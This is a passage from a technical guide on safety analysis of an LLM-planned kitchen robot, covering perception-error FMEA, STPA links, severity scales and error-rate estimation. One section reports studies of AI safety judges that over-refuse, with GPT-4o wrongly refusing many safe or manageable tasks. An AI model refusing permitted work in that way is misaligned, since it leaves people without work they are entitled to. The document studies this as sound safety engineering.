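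It is easy to fill the "cause" column with unhelpful phrases. Molloy and McDermid's example tables for a lane-centring system repeat much the same causes in every row, such as "Malfunctioning camera unit" and "Incorrect interpretation of camera data". The second is too vague for an engineer to fix. Copying errors are also easy to make in long worksheets. Under the guideword "less", one of their rows says the system reports a bend as sharper than it is, which was probably copied from the "more" row above it.

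Their tables do have a useful column for the situation. If the software misses the lane markings, the car may drift into the next lane on a motorway, but into oncoming traffic on a two-way road. In the kitchen, a hand missing from the scene description is far more likely to lead to an injury at lunchtime than at night, when the room is usually empty. A team that expects such differences can split a row by situation.

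Some faults that can spoil an entry do not need their own row here. An altered image, the usual effect in Ceccarelli and Secci's camera FMEA, would be listed as a cause in the kitchen worksheet, and the fogged lens that produced it would have its own row in an FMEA of the camera. Campean and colleagues describe the same rule in the car industry's handbook: if a function receives a wrong input, the failure mode belongs to the function before it.

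### Adaptations for learned perception

A learned classifier can confuse any class with any other, with consequences that depend on the pair, whereas a conventional part has a few failure modes that engineers know from experience. Salay, Angus and Czarnecki introduced Classification FMEA in 2019 for classifiers in automated driving. According to *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), it identifies a perception model's failure modes and their levels of risk. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) defines its failure mode as "class A read as class B" and assigns a severity level to every combination of true and reported sign.

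The severity of a misclassification in the kitchen also depends on its direction. Recording drain cleaner as dish soap can lead to someone being poisoned, whereas the reverse error puts dish soap in the chemicals cupboard. With 40 classes there are 40 × 39 = 1,560 ordered pairs, too many to give each its own FMEA row. The team can sort the classes by what the planner does with them, into groups such as food and drink, soap, harmful chemicals, crockery and sharp tools. Five groups leave 20 ordered pairs. The grouping hides differences within a group, so two chemicals that react with each other, such as bleach and an acidic descaler, need separate groups.

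Many perception errors have no effect on safety. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), which concerns self-driving cars, counts a perception error as safety-relevant only if it changes the planner's safety decision. A false alarm in a neighbouring lane may not change that decision. In the kitchen, a plate recorded as a bowl goes on the same shelf. This test can shorten the worksheet considerably, but a language planner may respond differently to the same text on another run or when the instruction is worded differently, so one harmless trial is weak evidence for deleting a row.

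The same paper separates errors that overestimate a risk from those that underestimate it. Overestimates can also cause harm, and the definition of safety-relevant errors covers unnecessary emergency manoeuvres. For example, the kitchen robot creates a hazard if it stops for a nonexistent person while holding a hot pan beside a real one.

### Correct output that is still hazardous

An FMEA based on guidewords starts from a deviation, so it can miss hazards that arise when perception is right. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) proposes four categories that include such cases, based on whether the output is accurate and whether developers anticipated that kind of output from the requirements and testing. A category is called a hazard contribution mode when it leads to a hazard.

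| Mode | Example in the kitchen |
|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | "Mug, full" is correct, but the state field does not distinguish cold water from boiling water |
| Expected with error | The position of a hand is 2.5 cm off, which the specification allows, and the gripper hits it |
| Unexpected and accurate | "Jug, full" is correct, but someone has filled the jug with hot frying oil, and the planner pours it into a wet sink |
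| Unexpected with error | Drain cleaner comes in a new pouch that looks like a fruit drink, and perception records it as juice |

A specification is a poor guide to what counts as a failure, as the misplaced hand shows. Smith and colleagues use separate limits on the size of an error for calling the output accurate, meeting the requirement and staying safe. Suppose perception counts as accurate within 1 cm and meets its requirement within 3 cm, but the skill program leaves only 2 cm between the arm and a hand. An error of 2.5 cm meets the requirement but causes a collision. A team that defines failure as breaking the specification will leave that error out of the worksheet.

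Smith and colleagues see little conceptual difference between the expected and unexpected modes but separate them because the remedies differ. Better data and training can prevent many expected problems, while handling unexpected ones depends more on recovery, detection during operation, and protective mechanisms elsewhere in the system. They intend the scheme for use alongside FMEA and support it with examples, but do not test whether analysts who use it find more hazards. The kitchen team could add a tenth prompt, "correct but insufficient", to each field, which would lead analysts directly to the boiling water.

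### Errors that build up over time

A worksheet row describes an error as if it happened once, but perception produces a new result many times a second. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) address this for automated driving in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, which presents a model of how errors cause harm (STEAM) and a method for applying it (MoSAFE). If a detector misses an obstacle in a single camera frame, the car may briefly fail to brake, then compensate by braking harder. If it keeps missing the obstacle, the car eventually has too little distance left to stop. The failure mode is therefore a pattern of errors with a size and a duration, which they call a hazardous error pattern.

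MoSAFE works backwards from a collision to the pattern of perception errors that could cause it. The analyst models the vehicle and its surroundings, finds how large a deviation in the vehicle's behaviour would cause a collision, and works out the weakest condition on the errors that would produce that deviation. A requirement can then limit how often the pattern may occur.

In an example of SD-8, the unstable hand, the skill program receives ten scene updates a second, pauses the arm whenever a hand is in its path, and resumes when the hand disappears from the list. The arm moves at 0.5 metres per second, so it advances 5 cm during each update that misses the hand. It starts 60 cm from the hand and needs 10 cm to stop, which leaves 50 cm, or ten missed updates. More than ten will cause a collision, whether consecutive or scattered over a minute. Fewer may be enough in practice, because the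 arm also moves forward as it stops for each pause.

"Hand missing from more than ten updates in one approach" is a better failure mode than "unstable" because a tester can count the missed updates. The more precise wording also makes it clear that requiring perception never to miss a hand in three updates in a row would not help if the misses came one at a time.

The derivation works because the skill program follows a fixed rule that the team can trace backward. A language planner has no such rule, so the team would have to test it with sequences of scene descriptions and record which ones led to a dangerous call.

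### FMEA of the training process

Despite its similar name, ML FMEA has a different subject, the machine-learning pipeline. In *Introducing The ML FMEA*, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues adapt process FMEA, which factories use to examine each step of production. They analyse eleven steps, from requesting and collecting data, through training and tuning, to deploying the model and analysing feedback. One failure mode of the first step is a request that takes so long that the model trains on outdated information, for example from another season. For each failure mode, they suggest a remedy that machine-learning engineers already know.

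The pipeline analysis can supply causes for the kitchen worksheet. Under the "validate data" step, the team could enter "nobody checks 'cold' labels against a measured temperature". The effect is a network that treats any pan away from a hob as cold, which is the cause in SD-1. But an incomplete training set could lead to a scald, an uncleared counter or nothing at all, and the team cannot tell which from an analysis that ends at the model. Schmitt and colleagues help a team improve how it builds perception, and the team can use the scene description worksheet to see which improvements would protect someone.

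### Single errors and combinations

Each FMEA row normally covers one deviation and assumes that everything else is correct. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, regard this as a general limitation of FMEA and suggest adding fault trees to cover combinations of deviations.

Suppose the kitchen team tells the planner never to hand over a pan if its state is "hot" or its relations include "near the hob". A hot pan is standing near the hob. If perception wrongly records the pan as cold, the relation still blocks the handover. If it only gets the location wrong and records "near the sink", the state blocks the handover. If perception makes both errors, the planner hands over the hot pan. An FMEA analyst who considers each error separately would find no effect on people in either row.

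The two errors could easily occur together. Steam from a kettle might obscure that side of the image, so the perception system would have to infer both the pan's state and its surroundings from incomplete visual data.

The 1980 standard partly addresses this problem by requiring the analyst to consider a second failure when the first would go unnoticed. In this case, nobody would notice that the pan was listed as cold, because the rule prevents the burn. But applying this requirement to every pair is laborious, since nine failure modes for each of ten objects give 90 single deviations and 4,005 pairs.

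STPA finds the combination with less searching. The analyst starts from HO-1, in which the planner hands over an object hot enough to burn. The rule allows this only if the planner treats the pan as neither hot nor near the hob, so the analyst looks only for errors that produce both mistakes. STPA also covers bad decisions, which can occur without any error in the scene description.

An advantage of FMEA is that the analyst works through a fixed list, whereas an STPA analyst can stop after finding a few convincing reasons for a command. The kitchen team's STPA loss scenarios, for example, did not include a rubber glove that looks like a hand. Applying the FMEA guideword "invented" to each kind of object makes that case hard to overlook.

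### What comparisons have found

Sulaman and colleagues applied STPA and FMEA to a car's forward collision avoidance system, which warns the driver and then brakes. One of them had already analysed the system with STPA. A second, who had experience with safety-critical systems, carried out the FMEA from the same documents without reviewing the earlier results. They then matched the two lists of hazards and sorted them into component interaction, software, human, component and system errors, to test the claim that STPA finds more of the first three types. They concluded that the methods gave similar results, and estimated that both had taken about the same time.

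This was a qualitative case study with one analyst per method, so nobody can separate the effect of the method from that of the person. The STPA analyst also made the first match between the lists. The FMEA was broader than the traditional kind, because it assigned functions to each component and covered software defects, timing and an attacker posing as a measuring device. An FMEA that broad would naturally come closer to STPA, which is encouraging for a team that plans to analyse information rather than parts.

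Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's experiment with 21 students gives figures for a controlled comparison.

| Average per task | STPA | FMEA | Fault tree analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all listed safety requirements | 44.3% | 32.6% | 23.1% |
| Share of requirement types covered | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| Time in minutes | 116 | 94 | 88 |

STPA produced about a third more requirements than FMEA and took about a quarter longer. The students worked in three groups of seven, and each group submitted one joint list per task, so each average comes from only three lists. The STPA groups used nearly all of their two-hour sessions and might have found more requirements with more time.

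Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first measure "recall", which normally means the fraction of all existing requirements that a method finds. Their three values add up to 100 per cent. If two methods had found the same requirement and the total had counted it once, the sum would be higher. Either the lists had nothing in common, which is unlikely for the same systems, or the total included duplicates. The figures therefore measure how much each method produced but not how far the results overlapped, which matters more to a team deciding whether to use both methods.

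Neither comparison involved a language planner or an FMEA of individual scene fields. The two comparisons suggest that a team with time for only one method would get more from STPA, but an FMEA might still add something.

### Linking the worksheet to the unsafe control actions

The last column of the worksheet shows the UCAs each row can lead to. The team should also build the list in reverse, starting from each UCA and asking what information it depends on.

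| UCA | Information needed | Worksheet rows |
|---|---|---|
| HO-1, P-1, P-6, P-7 | Whether the object is burning hot | SD-1, SD-9 |
| HO-2, P-2 | Whether the object is a harmful chemical | SD-3, SD-9 |
| HO-3, P-4 | Where people's bodies are | SD-2, SD-8 |
| HO-4 | Which way a sharp edge faces | None |
| HO-5 | Who owns the object | None |
| HO-6 | Whether the receiving hand is in place | SD-4, SD-7 |
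| HO-7 | Whether the gripper holds the object | None |
| P-3 | Whether the object is something other than a chemical | SD-9 |
| P-5 | Whether the surface can support the object | None |
| P-8 | What is lying on the stand | SD-6 |

HO-4, HO-5 and P-5 have no rows because the scene description has no field for the direction of an edge, an owner or the strength of a surface. Applying guidewords to the existing fields could not have revealed the missing fields. The team has to add them or restrict the robot, for example by forbidding it to hand over knives. HO-7 depends on the gripper's sensor, so its rows belong in an FMEA of the gripper. P-3 has only the general row on overconfidence and needs its own row for dish soap recorded as drain cleaner.

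SD-5, the misplaced stand, has no UCA because the planner's command was right and the arm carried it out in the wrong place. The team links this row to a loss scenario for faulty execution and directly to hazards H-2 and H-6. If a row leads to neither a UCA nor a hazard, the error may be harmless or the team may have missed a UCA, so someone should check before deleting the row.

The team should not copy the worksheet's false values into the UCAs, because UCAs describe the true state of the scene. The identifiers are enough to connect the two documents. If the team later fits a temperature sensor, it can follow the links from SD-1 to the four UCAs it must re-examine.

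## Assigning severity

The severity, occurrence and detection columns in the worksheet for the scene description are still empty. To fill in severity, the team has to rate each error together with a plan that follows from it, because severity measures harm and a wrong entry hurts nobody until the planner acts on it. The failure mode "hot pan recorded as cold", for example, has no single severity rating. If an employee asks for the pan, the robot puts hot metal into a bare hand, but if the employee asks for a spatula, the error has no effect.

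*GuardianBench* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a test for household robots built around this dependence on the plan. Each of its 1,512 pairs combines one image with two ordinary instructions, only one of which is dangerous in that scene. In one living room, lighting a scented candle on the coffee table is safe, but lighting it and putting it on the windowsill could set fire to the curtains. Neither the room nor the instruction is hazardous by itself. *EMBGuard* (2026), which presents a safety checker for robot actions, also attributes risk to how an action interacts with an object rather than to the scene alone.

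### A procedure for rating an error

The kitchen team can rate each worksheet row in four steps:

1. List the plans that could follow from the error. The team goes through the six skills and the instructions that employees commonly give. Running the planner on the wrong description may reveal plans that nobody thought of.
2. Write down the worst credible harm for each plan.
3. Record the assumptions behind it, above all who is present.
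4. Give the row the highest severity on the list, or split the row if the plans differ widely.

The word "credible" in the second step requires judgement. Leveson (2019), in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, warns that rating uncertain consequences by the worst case gives every event a high severity. Even a small burn could become infected and kill someone. Leveson adds that rating consequences by the expected case may be too optimistic. The kitchen team might count a harm as credible if it could follow from the plan in ordinary use, without a second, unrelated accident.

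A hazard's severity can depend heavily on who is present. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) gives the example of a knife left within a child's reach, a danger that the planner has to infer from context. For the staff kitchen, the team assumes that everyone present is an adult with bare hands. If the company holds a family day, a child could drink from the bottle of drain cleaner, and the team would have to redo the rating.

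The team should not give an error a lower severity for being rare, because the occurrence rating covers that. It also should not assume that the employee will feel the heat and let go in time. Leveson found that risk assessments often rely on a flight crew to recognise a problem and respond correctly, even though investigators often blame accidents on the crew's failure to do so.

### Hazardous misperception patterns

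Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, developed a formal way to pair an error with the situations in which it matters. They work on automated driving, where a missed vehicle may be dangerous close to the car and harmless far away. A hazardous misperception pattern is a pair ⟨HBSS, MP⟩:

- HBSS, the "hazardous behaviour sensitive scenario", is a situation in which some behaviour of the car would lead to a crash, given how other road users react.
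- MP, the misperception pattern, is the set of error sequences that would cause that behaviour.

In Salay and colleagues' example, a car drives towards a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h. It normally brakes comfortably and stops 4 metres short. Using physics and simulation, they found that the shortest dangerous interruption in braking was 0.48 seconds, starting 19.65 metres from the stopped vehicle. Perception processes ten frames a second, so the interruption has to last five frames. The tracking software also keeps a vehicle in memory until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, so the detector must miss the vehicle in at least 14 frames to cause a crash.

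They then set an upper limit on the probability of a crash by multiplying three factors:

P(crash) ≤ P(crash | HBSS, MP) × P(MP | HBSS) × P(HBSS)

The factors are how often the errors lead to a crash in that situation, how often the errors occur in it, and how often the situation arises. Salay and colleagues cautiously set the first to 1 and estimated the others at about 0.0001 and 0.0022. Their product is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for any tenth of a second. Salay and colleagues assume that each miss is independent of the last, but acknowledge that this is wrong for unusual-looking cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it.

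The calculation does not include severity as a factor. Where crashes differ in severity, Salay and colleagues suggest a separate calculation for each severity level. For example, if a car turns left in front of oncoming traffic, a faster oncoming vehicle makes the crash worse, and fewer missed detections may be enough to cause it.

The three kitchen errors can be written as pairs in the same way.

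| Row | Situation in which the error matters | Error pattern | Situation in which it is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD-1: hot pan recorded as "cold" | Someone with bare hands asks for the pan | The entry is wrong when the planner chooses the skill | Nobody moves or touches the pan until it has cooled |
| SD-2: no entry for a hand | The hand is where the arm is about to go | The entry is missing until the arm can no longer stop | The robot works at the other end of the counter |
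| SD-3: drain cleaner recorded as "dish soap" | The robot leaves the bottle where people expect soap | The entry is wrong when the planner chooses the destination | The cleaner collects the bottle before anyone uses it |

The car's software can recover from a few missed frames, but one wrong entry for the pan may cause a burn. The planner may read the entry only once before it calls "hand over", and the skill program does not check the temperature again.

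### Three scales

FMEA usually rates severity from 1 to 10. In *PFMEA Severity Occurence Detection Criteria*, 1 means the customer will probably not notice the failure, 2 or 3 means slight annoyance, 4 to 6 means some dissatisfaction, and 7 or 8 means an inoperable product. *Application of Failure Modes and Effects Analysis in the Engineering Design Process* (2021) reserves 9 and 10 for safety issues. This leaves only two ratings for all injuries, from a bruise to a death. The kitchen team could use 9 for an injury that heals and 10 for a lasting injury or death.

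Criteria written for manufactured products can also be hard to apply to machine learning. *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) introduced its own severity, occurrence and detection criteria after the traditional ones proved ambiguous. Its analysis of the training process also has an added "Step Zero", in which the team defines the problem and analyses the hazards of the whole system.

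The machinery standard ISO 13849-1 uses a risk graph, a decision tree with three questions. IFA (2017), the German social accident insurers' institute for occupational safety, explains the choices in the 2015 edition, which a 2023 edition has since replaced:

- Injury: S1 means slight and normally reversible, and S2 means serious, so normally irreversible or fatal.
- Exposure: F2 applies if people enter the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes or spend more than a twentieth of the operating time there. Otherwise the choice is F1.
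- Avoidance: P1 means that a person can escape the harm under specific conditions, and P2 that escape is scarcely possible.

The answers lead to the required performance level, which sets how reliable a safety function has to be.

| Injury | Exposure | Level if avoidance is possible (P1) | Level if it is scarcely possible (P2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | F1 | a | b |
| S1 | F2 | b | c |
| S2 | F1 | c | d |
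| S2 | F2 | d | e |

IFA's worked example is a guillotine for cutting stacks of paper. Its clamping bar can break bones and its knife can amputate a limb (S2). Operators constantly reach under both to position the paper (F2), and both drop too fast to dodge (P2). The safety functions therefore need performance level e.

ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification, also sets limits on contact force and pressure for robots that work alongside people. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) report in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard, includes part of its content. Force and pressure need separate limits because the same force produces more pressure on a smaller area. A force of 100 newtons spread over 10 square centimetres of skin produces a pressure of 10 newtons per square centimetre, but on half a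 square centimetre under the rim of a mug it produces 200 newtons per square centimetre.

These limits only separate contacts that are within them from contacts that are not, so they do not grade an injury, and they do not cover heat or chemicals. ISO 10218 is for industrial settings and excludes applications on mobile platforms, so the team can use the limits only as guidance for the wheeled kitchen robot. The limits can still help with the severity rating, because engineers can measure whether a contact stays within them. If tests show that the arm cannot exceed the limits even when it traps a hand, the team can rate the harm lower. A lower rating would not be justified if the robot reduced its force only near people listed in the scene description, because the hidden hand is not listed.

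Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, notes that preventing a cause or detecting it sooner does not change how bad the effect is. Lowering the severity usually takes a new design concept, such as an arm too weak to crush a finger.

### Rating the three kitchen errors

The team follows the four steps and finds that the missing hand needs two rows, because the same missing entry can lead to injuries of different severity. Suppose tests have shown that the arm can bruise fingers but not break them. If the robot places a mug behind the cereal box, any bruise will heal. If it places a knife there, the blade could sever a tendon.

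| Row and plan | Worst credible harm | FMEA severity | Risk graph | Required level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-1: hands over the hot pan | Deep burn that leaves a scar | 10 | S2, F1, P2 | d |
| SD-2a: places a mug behind the box | Bruised fingers | 9 | S1, F2, P2 | c |
| SD-2b: places a knife behind the box | Severed tendon | 10 | S2, F2, P2 | e |
| SD-3: leaves the drain cleaner by the sink | Lasting eye damage from a splash | 10 | S2, F2, P1 | d |

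The exposure ratings depend on how people use the kitchen. Employees take something from the gripper about once an hour, for a few seconds, which gives F1. They spend far more than a twentieth of the robot's operating time at the counter, and someone uses the sink every few minutes, so the other rows get F2. Harm from the pan is hard to avoid because the pan shows no sign of heat, and a hand between the box and the wall has no room to move. Someone who picks up the drain cleaner can turn the bottle round and read the label, so SD-3 gets P1.

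The FMEA scale barely separates the four rows. The risk graph separates them more because it also includes exposure and avoidance, but its result applies to a safety function rather than to an error. For SD-1, a function for keeping hot objects out of people's hands would have to reach level d. The result for SD-3 is harder to use because the splash may happen hours after the robot has left, when stopping the arm would not prevent it.

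ISO 13849-1 allows designers to reduce the required level by one step if a hazardous event is unlikely. According to IFA, the evidence can be reliability data or the accident history of comparable machines. A new type of kitchen robot has no such history, and a perception network's test score is little evidence of how well it detects hot pans if the test set contained none. The team should therefore not reduce the levels.

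### Why multiplying the ratings misleads

The risk priority number, the product of the three ratings, runs from 1 to 1,000. FMEA teams traditionally deal with the highest numbers first.

An error that could cause a lasting injury has a severity of 10. If its cause is rare (occurrence 2) and existing checks catch most cases (detection 3), its risk priority number is 10 × 2 × 3 = 60. If the robot leaves a tub of ice cream on the counter and someone has to throw it away, the severity is 4, the occurrence 6 and the detection 4, so the number is 4 × 6 × 4 = 96. A team that starts with the highest number would therefore address the ice cream error before the one that could injure someone.

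The calculation treats ranks as quantities. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily two and a half times as bad. Raising a rating from 1 to 2 doubles the product, while raising it from 9 to 10 adds only 11 per cent. If a lasting injury were 1,000 times as bad as wasted ice cream and a hundredth as likely, it would still account for ten times the expected harm. Salay and colleagues can multiply their three factors because these are probabilities.

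This objection applies to all risk priority numbers. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which uses them for radiotherapy, acknowledges that statements such as "twice the risk" have no formal validity and that averaging several raters' scores is not justified. It adds that a larger number does not necessarily mean a higher risk, especially when severity is high and occurrence is low. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) questions the detection factor, asking whether a hazard is any less severe because someone can detect it.

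### Action priority

In 2019, the American and German car industry associations, AIAG and VDA, published an FMEA handbook that replaces the multiplication with a table. The analyst uses the three ratings to look up an action priority. The table gives severity the most weight, then occurrence, then detection. For a high priority, the team must make an improvement or justify in writing why the existing controls are enough. For a medium priority it should do one or the other, and for a low priority it may do nothing.

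Barsalou compares two failures that both have a risk priority number of 120. One could kill or injure someone but has an excellent check (severity 10, occurrence 6, detection 2). The other has an almost unnoticeable effect but hardly any check (2, 6, 10). The first gets a high action priority and the second a low one, which is clearly better than ranking them equally.

However, the table still ranks the injury below the ice cream. In the version that Barsalou reproduces, the injury's ratings of 10, 2 and 3 give a low priority, while the ice cream's ratings of 4, 6 and 4 give a medium one. At a severity of 10, 18 of the 100 possible combinations of occurrence and detection give a low priority, including every combination with an occurrence of 1, even where no check could catch the error. A team that underestimates how often perception confuses two objects could therefore follow the table correctly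 and ignore a potentially fatal error.

Barsalou also tested whether action priority saves work, using 10,000 random combinations of ratings. Action priority was high for 3,199 of them, while 5,141 had a risk priority number of at least 100, about as many as had high or medium action priority. Real worksheets do not contain random ratings, and the threshold of 100 was only for comparison, so the saving in practice could be quite different. For safety, it matters more that 249 of the high-priority combinations had a risk priority number below 100, so a team using that cut-off would have missed them.

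The kitchen team can avoid the remaining problem by first reviewing every row with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its other ratings. It uses action priority to order the rows within that group, and it reviews the injury row before the ice cream row because the injury is more severe.

### How an unsafe control action inherits its severity

STPA has no severity rating for UCAs. Berger (2024) notes in *STPA Guide* that an analysis can produce hundreds or thousands of UCAs and loss scenarios that all appear equally important. A simple way to rank them is to follow the links between STPA's steps from each one to its losses. HO-1, handing over an object hot enough to burn, leads to hazard H-2, which leads to losses L-1 (injury) and L-2 (damage). HO-1 therefore takes its severity from L-1, the worse of the two.

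Leveson recommends working from losses to hazards in risk assessment generally. Stakeholders first rank the losses, and each hazard then takes its severity from the losses it can lead to. Starting from individual failures is harder because there are so many of them and their consequences are often unclear. Analysts can also miss dangerous combinations this way. In a helicopter, losing the altitude reading or internal communication may not cause an accident by itself, but losing both in poor visibility could. Similarly, the kitchen rule forbids handing over pans that are "hot" or "near the hob", so an error about either condition would get a low severity on its own. HO-1 still takes its severity from the burn.

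The inherited rating is coarse because L-1 covers everything from a bruise to a death, and 14 of the 15 UCAs for "hand over" and "place" can lead to it. The team can improve this a little by splitting L-1 into lasting and temporary injuries. The team can then check the ratings against the worksheet. If someone had given SD-1 a severity of 4, the team would find the mistake by tracing SD-1 to HO-1 and a lasting injury.

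Berger describes an optional method for ranking UCAs more finely. The analyst rates the severity, the time available to respond and the strength of the team's knowledge from 1 to 5, then multiplies the three ratings. Little time and weak knowledge get high numbers, so a poorly understood UCA moves up the list. Loss scenarios get two more factors, likelihood and knowledge of the scenario. In Berger's experience, the method shifted work to estimating the ratings instead of reducing the workload, though the ranking was useful when the results had to influence the design. The formula again multiplies ranks, but the kitchen team could use time and knowledge to order UCAs of equal severity without calculating a product.

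### Severity judged while the robot is running

A severity rating fixed during design has to cover every plan, so SD-1 keeps its rating of 10 even when nobody touches the pan. A model that judges each action just before the robot carries it out can take the current plan into account. In *HazardArena* (2026), a vision-language model receives the instruction, one camera image and a short description of the action, such as "pour". It returns a risk score between 0 and 1, a decision to allow or refuse the action, and a reason. The single score does not separate severity from likelihood, so 0.3 could mean a probable bruise or an improbable death. In *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), a model assigns a severity level, with danger to people as a separate category.

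Such judges need to detect when a change of plan makes a familiar scene dangerous. Lu and colleagues tested this on 16 vision-language models and based their main results on 13 of them. On average, these 13 approved 88.1 per cent of the safe instructions but recognised only 30.1 per cent of the dangerous ones. They judged both instructions in a pair correctly 24.1 per cent of the time, while random guessing would average 25 per cent. More capable models have since succeeded those tested, which included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The test also excludes some of the gravest cases. Lu and colleagues multiplied severity by likelihood, each rated from 1 to 5, and discarded dangerous instructions that scored below 9. This rules out a fatal but very unlikely outcome, which scores 5.

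Judges can also be too cautious. In *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety*, Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o separate tasks a robot should refuse, such as putting a metal cup in a microwave, from tasks it could do with care, such as carrying coffee around a laptop. They varied whether the model received the scene as text or as an image, and whether it had to choose its answer from a fixed set of safety functions.

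| Input and form of answer | Dangerous tasks refused | Manageable tasks wrongly refused | Safe tasks wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text description, free answer | 96 of 96 | 83 of 93 | 58 of 90 |
| Image, free answer | 96 of 96 | 78 of 93 | 49 of 90 |
| Text description, fixed functions | 96 of 96 | 24 of 93 | 30 of 90 |
| Image, fixed functions | 96 of 96 | 0 of 93 | 0 of 90 |

Sosa Guzmán and colleagues attribute the wrong refusals to context lost when software turns an image into text. From their figures, the form of the answer seems to have mattered more, since the image alone helped little. Newer models may need less help, as GPT-6 wrongly refused no tasks in a separate comparison, even without the fixed functions.

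A judge may be too cautious when a description is incomplete, but it can be too confident when the description is wrong. If a hot pan is described as "pan, by the sink, cold, confidence 0.91", the judge will reason correctly from that description and rate the handover as harmless. The planner makes the same mistake because it relies on the same description.

Giving the judge the camera image might not help with any of the three kitchen errors, because the missing information is not in the image either. A capable judge might still infer that any pan in a working kitchen could be hot. That would prevent the burn, but many cold pans would also be treated as hot.

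A correct severity rating does not guarantee a safe response either. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) scores recognising a risk separately from handling it, and finds a gap between correct judgements and feasible actions. A judge that refuses a handover after the robot has picked up the hot pan may leave the robot holding it within someone's reach, which is itself an unsafe control action (P-6). *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* points out that verdicts can also differ from one evaluation to the next.

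The kitchen team can still use a judge if the judge can add precautions, such as sending a pan to the heat-proof stand, but cannot remove any that the team based on the design-time rating. SD-1 then keeps its severity of 10 even when the judge reads that the pan is cold.

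## Estimating how often errors occur and how many are caught

The kitchen team has rated severity, but the occurrence and detection columns of its worksheet are still empty. Suppose the team measures pans with a thermometer until it has found 1,000 that are hot enough to burn, and perception has reported 30 of them as cold. That is a confusion rate of 3 per cent. The rate of burns is lower, because nobody touches most of these pans until they have cooled. If the planner calls "hand over" for 20 per cent of the 30, the robot hands over 6 hot pans for every 1,000:

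30/1,000 × 0.20 = 6/1,000

With four hot pans a day and 250 working days, the kitchen has 1,000 hot pans and therefore about six hot handovers a year. These and all the kitchen figures below are invented. The severity rating of 10 for SD-1 applies to the handover, so the occurrence rating should count handovers. Counting all 30 false entries would overstate the event rate fivefold.

The same errors can look trivial with a different denominator. If the kitchen also has 9,000 cold pans a year, all correctly reported, then 30 of 9,030 "cold" entries are wrong, or 0.33 per cent. A supplier could truthfully advertise that 99.7 per cent of "cold" entries are right, but the error rate would still be more than three times the 0.1 per cent limit that follows from treating a burn as 1,000 times as bad as a detour to the stand.

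The 20 per cent handover rate must also be measured on pans described as cold, not averaged over all pans, because a planner is more likely to hand over a pan described as cold than one described as hot. With 30 errors in 1,000 pans, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the confusion rate is about 2.1 to 4.3 per cent, which corresponds to between four and nine hot handovers a year.

Hot pans that perception reports correctly can also end up in someone's hand. Suppose the planner hands over 1 per cent of those, because it misreads the entry or makes a bad decision. The full calculation is then:

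P(handover | hot) = P("cold" | hot) × P(handover | "cold", hot) + P("hot" | hot) × P(handover | "hot", hot)

= 0.03 × 0.20 + 0.97 × 0.01 = 0.0157

Of the 15.7 hot handovers per 1,000 pans, 6 come from a wrong description and 9.7 from the planner. Perfect perception would cut the total to 10, a reduction of about 36 per cent. It would not remove all 6, because the planner would hand over 1 per cent of the 30 pans that had been wrongly described.

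### Many frames of one pan

Perception may look at a pan ten times before the planner acts, but a hot pan that looks cold in one frame looks cold in the next. If each look has a 3 per cent chance of error, the chance that all ten are wrong could therefore stay close to 3 per cent, and a majority vote would hardly help. If the errors were independent, all ten looks would be wrong only about once in 10¹⁵ cases. Voting works better against errors that vary between frames, such as the flickering entry for a half-hidden hand.

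The same mistake can make a test look larger than it is. Suppose the team's 1,000 images show only 20 pans, with 50 images of each. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent images with

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where *n* is the number of images, *m* the number per pan, and *ρ* the correlation between errors on the same pan. With *ρ* = 0.9, the 1,000 images are worth about 22. The team should therefore count pans, and vary the model of pan, the lighting and the day. It also learns little about other scenes by running the planner 100 times on one description, which only shows how much the planner's answers vary.

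### What a true description would fix

The invented figure of 1 per cent for the planner's own errors matters a great deal, and experiments that give planners a true description suggest that the real rate could be much higher. *SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) placed hazards, such as an unattended lit stove or a phone in the sink, in 30 simulated kitchens and tested 11 models in two roles. As a judge, the model looked at a scene and named any hazard. As a planner, a separate instance of the same model carried out a household task and had to deal with the hazard before continuing. Each test ran once with camera images alone and once with added text that correctly described the visible objects and their states.

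The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the following results, in per cent.

| Hazard | Recognised from image | Recognised with true text | Mitigated from image | Mitigated with true text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appliance misuse | 28.6 | 100 | 14.3 | 92.9 |
| Fall or trip | 29.4 | 76.5 | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| Fire | 100 | 100 | 29.4 | 100 |
| Property damage | 21.4 | 85.7 | 7.1 | 35.7 |
| Spoilage | 50.0 | 100 | 100 | 91.7 |
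| Unsanitary conditions | 85.7 | 92.9 | 35.7 | 28.6 |
| Average | 52.5 | 92.5 | 33.1 | 60.1 |

The true text cut the recognition failure rate by 84 per cent (from 47.5 to 7.5 per cent) but the mitigation failure rate by only 40 per cent (from 66.9 to 39.9 per cent). Appliance misuse was almost entirely a perception problem. For falls and trips, the text helped the model recognise the hazard but made no difference to what it did.

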